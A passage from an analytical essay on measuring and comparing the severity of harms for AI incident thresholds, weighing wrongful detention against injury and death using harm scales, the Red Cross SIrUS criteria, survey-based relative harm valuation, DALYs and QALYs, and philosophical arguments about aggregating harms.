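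Unlike the UN test, the Delphi scale consistently grades harm by whether it can be reversed only in its column on environmental damage. Its rights column combines gravity with the number of people affected, so 10,000 people wrongly held for a month and 10,000 wrongly held for ten years could both be "major" violations "affecting thousands". Under the UN test, the ten-year detentions are clearly worse in scale and harder to remedy.

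The test gives a clear order when one harm is worse on every measure, but it is less helpful when the measures conflict. If one system might blind 200 people and another might put two million under surveillance for a year, the first harm is graver for each person and harder to undo, while the second affects far more people. The test doesn't say how much weight each measure should get, so a company that could afford to fix only one system would have to decide for itself. This is a reasonable limit for a guide that expects companies to deal with all their severe harms eventually, though it would be a more serious problem for a regulator with a small staff.

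The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also lists kinds of harm without ranking them in its definition of an AI incident. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, use a definition with the same four headings. An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to one of the following:

- injury or harm to people's health;
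- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- damage to property, communities or the environment.

A single unlawful detention meets this definition even if no one is injured, but a lawful one does not. An incident register built on these headings would partly fill the gap left by records of deaths, because it would include wrongful detentions. According to Vei and colleagues, the OECD treats severity as one dimension of harm alongside others such as scope, geographic scale and how easily the harm can be quantified. These dimensions help officials describe an incident, but officials still have to decide which incidents deserve attention first.

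### Ranking the people harmed

Vei and colleagues try to rank harms without pricing them. Their method needs only an ordinal ranking, which orders harms without specifying how far apart they are. They argue that people may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, but not on how much worse.

Vei and colleagues applied the method to 816 annotations of incidents in AIAAIC, a public database. Annotators had recorded the kind of harm, such as physical or reputational, and the group that suffered it. The researchers then ranked nine groups by how serious it is when AI harms them, from artists at the bottom through workers, users and vulnerable groups to the general public at the top. A kind of harm scores high if it mostly affects groups near the top.

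The score is the area under a curve, which equals the average rank of the people harmed, adjusted to lie between 0 and 1. Physical harm scores 0.73, an average rank of about seven out of nine, which is the rank of vulnerable groups. Political and economic harm has the highest score, 0.85.

The method ranks victims rather than injuries, and under its ranking a worker's death adds less to the physical harm score than a bruise to a member of the general public. The score also ignores the number of incidents. Human rights and civil liberties had the most annotations for both vulnerable groups and users, but tied for sixth among the nine kinds of harm.

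Vei and colleagues call their order illustrative and invite others to substitute their own. The choice of order greatly affects the scores. Reversing it subtracts each score from one, as the table shows. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores they found for any order.

| Kind of harm | Published score | Score with the order reversed | Range over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
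| Physical | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.78 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.35 to 0.67 |

Completely reversing the order of the groups moves financial harm from last place to first. Nobody is likely to defend that order, but people could disagree about whether harm to a vulnerable group is worse than harm to the government, or whether workers belong above investors. Vei and colleagues describe their rankings as robust because they barely changed after up to five random swaps of neighbouring groups, but this test covers only small disagreements.

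The method's annotations record who suffered, and the order is based on a judgment about whose suffering matters most, so a critic can change the order without collecting new data. A version that ranked outcomes, with death above blindness and blindness above a month in jail, would be more useful for comparing lethal and non-lethal harm. It would still show only which harm is worse, not how many months in jail are as bad as one death.

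### The Red Cross and the grading of wounds

The Red Cross tried to grade the harm from weapons long before anyone tried to do the same for AI. Humanitarian law prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", but governments had no agreed way to measure either. After a symposium of doctors, lawyers and weapons experts in Montreux in March 1996, the Red Cross set up the SIrUS Project, named after the legal phrase's initials.

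The project looked for effects that follow from a weapon's design, and not from where a bullet happens to land. McClelland (2003), in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36 of Additional Protocol*, sets out its four criteria. A weapon would cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering if its design led to any of these results:

- a specific disease, abnormal physical or psychological state, permanent disability or disfigurement;
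- more than 25% of victims dying in the field, or more than 5% dying in hospital;
- wounds in the largest class of the Red Cross's own system, grade 3;
- effects for which doctors have no well-recognised and proven treatment.

The project's experts based the figures on military medical studies and the Red Cross's records of 26,636 weapon injuries. They found that ordinary bullets, bombs and shells killed no more than 22% of victims in the field and 5% in hospital, and caused grade 3 wounds in fewer than a tenth of those who reached hospital alive. A weapon that exceeded these rates was out of the ordinary. Blinding lasers met the first and last criteria without killing anyone, and anti-personnel mines met the first and third because they typically destroy a foot or leg.

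The project was a serious attempt to assess disability alongside death, and it had far better data than anyone has on AI. By April 1999, 13 national medical associations had endorsed it.

Yet the criteria also set uneven thresholds. A Taser makes the muscles of almost everyone it hits contract involuntarily. That is an abnormal physical state, so on a literal reading the Taser would meet the first criterion, even though most people suffer little or no injury. An ordinary rifle would meet none of the criteria, though it kills far more of the people it hits. A rubber bullet might also meet none, because it blinds people only when it strikes an eye.

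In January 2001 the Red Cross put the project to government experts at Jongny-sur-Vevey in Switzerland. Twenty states took part, including the United States, Britain, Russia and China (Daoust, 2001, *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SlrUS Project*). Some participants criticised the wound classification, but McClelland, a British Army lawyer who reviewed weapons, writes that the legal objection caused the most unease. The criteria supplied "only half the equation" because an injury is superfluous only in relation to military need, which they did not measure.

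The objection is legally sound. In 1996 the International Court of Justice described unnecessary suffering as harm beyond what an army must cause to achieve legitimate military aims. But the objection applies better to the original criteria than to the Red Cross's 1999 proposals, in which it asked states to weigh a weapon's military usefulness against its effects and to consider whether a less harmful weapon would do. Governments also had a practical reason to resist, since a numerical test would have made it easier for outsiders to condemn weapons that governments wanted to keep.

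A lawmaker who used the Delphi scale to decide which AI systems to ban would face the same objection, because the scale measures harm but not benefits. This omission matters less when the aim is only to decide which risks to study first.

*New wars, new weapons?* (Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, 2002) reports that the states at the meeting did not broadly accept the SIrUS proposals. The experts did agree that governments should review new weapons rigorously, with doctors and engineers as well as lawyers, especially when a weapon injures in an unfamiliar way. The Red Cross then began helping states set up such reviews, and the ICRC published a guide to them in 2006. A review lets each government weigh injuries against military need for itself, but Daoust and colleagues note that its conclusion does not bind any other state.

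## Comparing detention with injury and death by what people would trade

American judges have to weigh detention against other harms when they decide whether to jail someone before trial. The Supreme Court allows pretrial detention when the government's interest in safety outweighs the person's interest in liberty, but it has not explained how to compare the two. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson tried to compare them by asking people how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a crime, a method they call relative harm valuation.

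### How the survey works

People taking the online survey first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being a crime victim, so that they had both in mind. They then chose between the two, for example between a month in jail and a burglary. If someone chose the month, the jail term in the next question was a year. After a few of these choices, people stated how much jail time would be exactly as bad as the crime. They did this for burglary, robbery and serious assault.

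The questions were about the respondent's own life. In the UVA Law podcast *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, Stevenson explains that if the survey had asked about someone else going to jail, people might have assumed that person had done something wrong and cared less about their suffering. The survey also didn't ask what people would pay to prevent these harms. Economists often value such harms that way, but a rich person can offer far more than a poor one to avoid the same harm.

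The table shows the respondents' answers. Every row except the median comes from the study's figures, as reproduced in *Visualizing Relative Harm and Detention* (Carter, 2021).

| Time in jail that is as bad as the crime | Burglary | Robbery | Serious assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 day |
| 25th percentile | 5 hours | 6 hours | 5 days |
| Median | 1 day | 3 days | 1 month |
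| 75th percentile | 1 week | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| 90th percentile | 2 months | 1 month | 3.5 years |

At least half of the respondents would therefore rather suffer a serious assault than spend more than a month in jail. But the answers varied widely. For assault, the answer at the 90th percentile is more than 1,000 times the one at the 10th.

People who have never been in jail might exaggerate how bad it is. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Mayson and Stevenson report that nearly a third of the sample said that they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and that this group's median answers were almost identical to everyone else's. This is reassuring, but the check is fairly weak because the group includes people who know jail only through a loved one.

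### A second survey

Bambauer and Roth (2021), in *From Damage Caps to Decarceration*, arrived at the same method independently. They showed each person a written or video description of prison life, followed by one of four crimes, and asked for the longest time the person would spend in prison to prevent that crime. They kept 641 of 1,200 responses because the rest failed an attention check.

In their most serious scenario, an attacker with a baseball bat leaves the victim temporarily blind and in need of reconstructive surgery. The median respondent would spend a month in prison to avoid this, and the 75th percentile was six months. Stevenson and Mayson got the same two figures with different questions, so the one-month median is probably not due to one survey's wording.

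The surveys agree less on other points. Bambauer and Roth's median respondent would spend no time in prison to prevent a burglary, while Stevenson and Mayson's would accept up to a day. Bambauer and Roth also found that women were more willing than men to suffer a crime rather than go to prison, but Stevenson and Mayson found little difference between men and women.

Bambauer and Roth describe an earlier study by Nicolas Scurich that gives a stronger reason for caution. Scurich asked people to compare a violent assault with prison after a false conviction. Among those who thought false convictions were worse than false acquittals, the median respondent would rather suffer five assaults than spend one day in prison. Among those who thought the opposite, the median respondent would spend 30 days in prison to avoid a single assault. These answers differ by a factor of 150, so people's views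 about justice may influence what they say about their own suffering.

In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, the researchers who ran both surveys acknowledge that people may not be able to imagine jail or an assault accurately. They also note that the method covers only harm to the person directly affected. It leaves out harm to the children of detainees and assault victims. It may partly include some other effects, such as lost work. *Research roundup* (Nam-Sonenstein, 2024) collects evidence that even a day in jail can disrupt someone's ability to work, but respondents may already have been thinking of a lost job when they listed the hardships of jail.

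### What the answers imply for pretrial detention

If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, then jailing someone for a month to prevent crime does as much good as harm only if it prevents at least one such assault. Stevenson and Mayson compared this standard with results from a widely used risk assessment tool. Even in the tool's highest-risk group, only 2.5% of defendants were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one violent offence, so by the median answer it would do about 40 times as much harm as it prevented.

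This ratio is probably too high, because police don't make an arrest for every violent crime. If they made an arrest for one in four, the true rate would be 10%, and the court would still do ten times as much harm as it prevented. A more basic objection is that a defendant who seems likely to attack someone deserves less concern than the potential victim. Stevenson and Mayson agree that this intuition is strong, but reply that the law presumes defendants innocent and forbids punishing them before trial. The objection doesn't apply to people detained by mistake.

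The survey can't compare jail with death. Stevenson and Mayson left out murder because "most everyone would agree to a lifetime" in jail to avoid it, as quoted in a law school's summary of *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*. Comparing detention with death requires either a different question or a measure that already covers both.

### Disability-adjusted life years

Health researchers compare injury with death using disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* that the measure adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in ill health. It multiplies each year of ill health by a disability weight between 0 (perfect health) and 1 (equivalent to death).

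Someone who dies with 40 years left loses 40 DALYs. If losing an eye had a weight of 0.1 (an invented figure), someone who lived with the injury for 40 years would lose four DALYs, so ten such injuries would equal one death. Counting injuries this way would give proper weight to the eye injuries in Chile.

Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) give no weight to lost liberty. Researchers set the disability weights by asking people which of two described individuals is healthier, and a fit person is equally healthy in a cell or at home. According to *Estimating distributions of health state severity for the global burden of disease*, the weights are meant to capture limits on how people function rather than loss of welfare. A month in detention therefore adds no DALYs unless the detainee is injured, catches a disease or becomes depressed.

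Researchers made this choice in response to critics, who reasonably objected that a single set of weights could not suit every country, because the same disability may cause few problems in one society and great stigma in another. *The impact of social and psychological consequences of disease* describes how researchers tried to separate health from welfare in the 2010 revision. This makes the weights more comparable between countries but less useful for measuring harm done by police or jailers.

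Quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, measure health gained rather than lost. Researchers often set QALY weights by asking people how much of their life they would give up to live the rest in better health, a method called time trade-off. The same method would work for detention. If someone would give up five years of life to avoid ten years in prison, each year in prison would count as half lost. This would link detention to death, which relative harm valuation does not do, without asking anyone to imagine being murdered.

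A time trade-off might still give inconsistent answers. Turner and colleagues note that the usual method assumes people would give up the same share of their remaining life, however long that is. That seems doubtful for detention, because someone can lose a job in the first week. People may also care more about which years they lose than about how many. A parent of young children might prefer dying at 84 instead of 85 to spending this year in jail, which would make a year in jail worse than a year of being dead.

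### Years lost to prison

Some researchers count time in prison directly. *Years of life lost to prison* (Hogg, Druyts and colleagues, 2008) applies a method for estimating how long people live with a disability to imprisonment instead. It estimates that at the rates of 2000 to 2004, a Black American man could expect to spend 3.09 years of his life in prison or jail, compared with 0.50 years for a white man. *Years of life lost to incarceration* (Owusu-Bempah, Kanters and colleagues, 2014) uses the same method to compare Aboriginal and other Canadians.

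The method measures only how long people are in prison. It doesn't test whether a year there is worth nothing to the prisoner, as the word "lost" in both titles suggests. Most prisoners can still read, talk to their families and plan for their release, which is a reason to count each year as less than wholly lost.

### Wellbeing-years and money

A wellbeing-year is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a 0-to-10 scale, for one year. Unlike a DALY, it can cover lost liberty, but only to the extent that detention makes people less satisfied with their lives, so someone who got used to confinement would seem to lose less. *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease* raises this problem for disability. Many people with paraplegia adapt to it, and their wellbeing improves, but they still can't walk. The problem could be worse for lasting subjection, because people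 who have grown up under constant surveillance may report being quite satisfied.

Governments also use a monetary value of life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death, so economists would put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. American agencies use figures of roughly this size.

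A similar value for liberty has to come from a different source. In a cost-benefit study of prisons described by 80,000 Hours, David Roodman valued a lost year of liberty at $50,000. If a death is valued at $10 million and takes away 40 years of life, each lost year of life is worth $250,000, five times Roodman's figure. This ratio has limited meaning because the two figures were produced to answer different questions.

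### Ten thousand people held for 30 days

These methods give very different results for the earlier example of 10,000 people wrongly detained for 30 days each. Together the detainees lose 300,000 days, or about 821 years. The table is based on the assumptions that each death shortens a life by 40 years and that nobody is injured in custody.

| Method | Further assumption | The detentions are as bad as |
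|---|---|---|
| DALYs | Detainees stay healthy | 0 deaths |
| Money | A year of liberty is worth $50,000 and a life $10 million | About 4 deaths |
| Years of liberty, half weight | A year in detention is half lost | About 10 deaths |
| Wellbeing-years | Satisfaction falls from 7 to 2, and being dead counts as 0 | About 15 deaths |
| Years of liberty, full weight | A year in detention is wholly lost | About 21 deaths |
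| Relative harm valuation | A month in jail is as bad as a serious assault | 10,000 serious assaults |

California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is a useful comparison, although it doesn't cover detention. Every result expressed in deaths is below 50. If each assault counts as one serious injury, the survey result is 200 times that number.

The last two rows can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose 30 days in jail is as bad as losing 30 days of life, and also as bad as a serious assault. Forty years contain about 487 periods of 30 days, so a death that loses forty years of life is as bad as about 487 serious assaults. Therefore, 10,000 serious assaults are as bad as about 21 deaths.

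Most of the gap therefore comes from the law, which gives one serious injury the same weight as one death. That is a reasonable shortcut for an explosion or a pathogen, which usually kills some people and injures others, so either count shows that a disaster has happened. But it is a poor way to compare how bad injuries and deaths are, because anyone who accepts both it and the survey's median has to treat a wrongful month in jail as equal to a death, which almost nobody believes. It is more defensible to conclude that the detentions are about as bad as 10 to 20 deaths, and also about as bad as thousands of serious injuries, a harm that would be far above the threshold if it were physical.

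### Which assumptions matter most

Detention totaling 10,000 months is as bad as more than 50 serious assaults under almost any answer people gave in the surveys. At Bambauer and Roth's 95th percentile, a serious assault is as bad as 31 months in prison, so 10,000 months would equal about 320 assaults. The total would fall to 50 only if someone were willing to spend more than 16 years in jail to avoid one assault. These figures assume that a stay twice as long is twice as bad, which neither survey tested.

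The result depends more on what counts as a serious injury. The victim in Bambauer and Roth's scenario, who is temporarily blind and needs surgery, would probably qualify. Stevenson and Mayson's respondents may have pictured milder attacks, but the total would reach the threshold even if only about one assault in 200 caused a serious injury.

The equivalent number of deaths depends heavily on the age of the people who die. If they would otherwise have lived another 16 years instead of 40, the detentions would equal about 51 deaths at full weight. Under a count of lost years, an old person's death is always less serious than a young person's. Some people find that sensible for health spending, but homicide law makes no such distinction.

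The estimates also leave out what happens after release. *Death and disappearance* cites Evelyn Patterson's study of New York parolees, which found that each year in prison reduced life expectancy by two years. If detention had the same effect, the detainees would lose a further 1,640 years of life, equal to about 41 deaths, and the total at full weight would rise from 21 to about 62. But Patterson studied people leaving state prisons, and a month's detention may not have a proportionate effect. She also found that life expectancy eventually returned to its earlier level, according to *The association between drug use and mortality in a norwegian prison cohort*. The after-effects are a reason to treat 21 as a low estimate at full weight, but not to replace it with 62.

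Money values vary the most. If people would pay $60,000 to prevent a serious assault, and a month in jail is equally bad, the detentions would cost $600 million, the same as 60 deaths. That is about 15 times the result from Roodman's figure.

### Whether many smaller harms can outweigh a death

All these calculations add up harm to different people, and some philosophers reject that step. They may agree that 10,000 people lost 821 years in total but point out that no single person lost more than a month, whereas someone who dies loses the rest of their life.

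Alastair Norcross defends adding up harms across people in *Comparing Harms* (1997). Most people would agree that it is worse for some large number of people to be paralysed than for one person to die. It is worse still for a much larger number to suffer something slightly milder than paralysis. If one repeats this step often enough, and "worse than" carries over from each step to the next, some enormous number of headaches is worse than a death. Norcross adds that societies already act on this view. A lower speed limit would save lives, but most people oppose one because it would slow millions of journeys.

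T. M. Scanlon's best-known example, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), counts against letting many smaller harms outweigh one larger harm. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. To free him now, rescuers must interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they must do so however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's. The example is convincing, but a month in jail is much worse than missing part of a football match. Scanlon allows that the number of people harmed might matter when the smaller harm is still serious compared with the larger one.

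In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve proposes a test for whether many smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one. They can if a person could reasonably spare themselves one of the smaller harms instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches outweighs a death. But a person may arguably refuse to give up both legs to save a stranger, so if enough people would each lose both legs, their losses can outweigh a death.

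A month in jail is a borderline case. Many people would think it wrong to let a stranger die to avoid a month in jail, and if they are right, even a million such months would not outweigh one death. Ten years in prison would probably pass the test. The same 821 years of lost liberty could therefore outweigh a death if 82 people each served ten years, but not if 10,000 people each served a month. This fits the common intuition that long detentions are worse than their length alone suggests. The drawback is a sharp boundary, since at some point one more day would turn a harm that can never outweigh a death into one that can.

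The case for adding up harms across people is stronger before anyone knows who will be harmed. In a country of 10 million people, a system that wrongly detains 10,000 of them for a month gives each person a 1 in 1,000 chance of detention. A system that kills 21 people gives each person about a 1 in 480,000 chance of death. People accept risks of death that small for convenience, so many might reasonably prefer the second system. Scanlon's supporters could reply that 21 people will still die, and that their complaint is just as strong even though nobody could name them in advance.

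Lawmakers face an easier choice than the rescuers do, because a duty to report wrongful detentions doesn't require anyone to let a person die. Even someone who rejects adding up harms across people can support it. The dispute over adding up harms matters more when a regulator has only enough staff to investigate one system.

### The view that liberty and life share no scale

Another objection is that liberty and life are too different to measure in the same unit. Joseph Raz offers a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose someone cannot say whether a month in jail or a serious assault is worse. If the two were equally bad, taking one day off the jail term would make jail the better option. If the person still can't choose, the two were not equal, and no precise exchange rate exists.

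Many people would probably be unable to choose. Relative harm valuation hides this because it makes everyone settle on an exact length of time. A better version could let people say they can't decide, and report the range of jail terms for which they said so. But even without an exact exchange rate, people can still rank two harms when one is much greater. Stevenson says people were comfortable comparing large harms directly, and that almost nobody would spend more than a year in jail to avoid a burglary.

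Some people believe the state may never jail a responsible adult just to prevent a future crime, however great the benefit. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge that many thoughtful people take this view, but reply that democracies already detain people to prevent harm, in quarantine for example. Critics of preventive detention may fairly answer that governments are wrong to do so. Their view is still compatible with measuring severity, because someone who thinks all such detention is wrong can also think that a year of it is worse than a day.

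A legislature that doubts there is a common scale for casualties and wrongful detention could set a separate threshold for each. If it chose 50 casualties and 100,000 days of detention, the 10,000 detentions would amount to three times the detention threshold, and nobody would have to convert them into deaths. The two thresholds would imply an exchange rate of 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, per casualty only if the legislature thought they marked equal amounts of harm. It might instead have decided that each was enough to justify a report.
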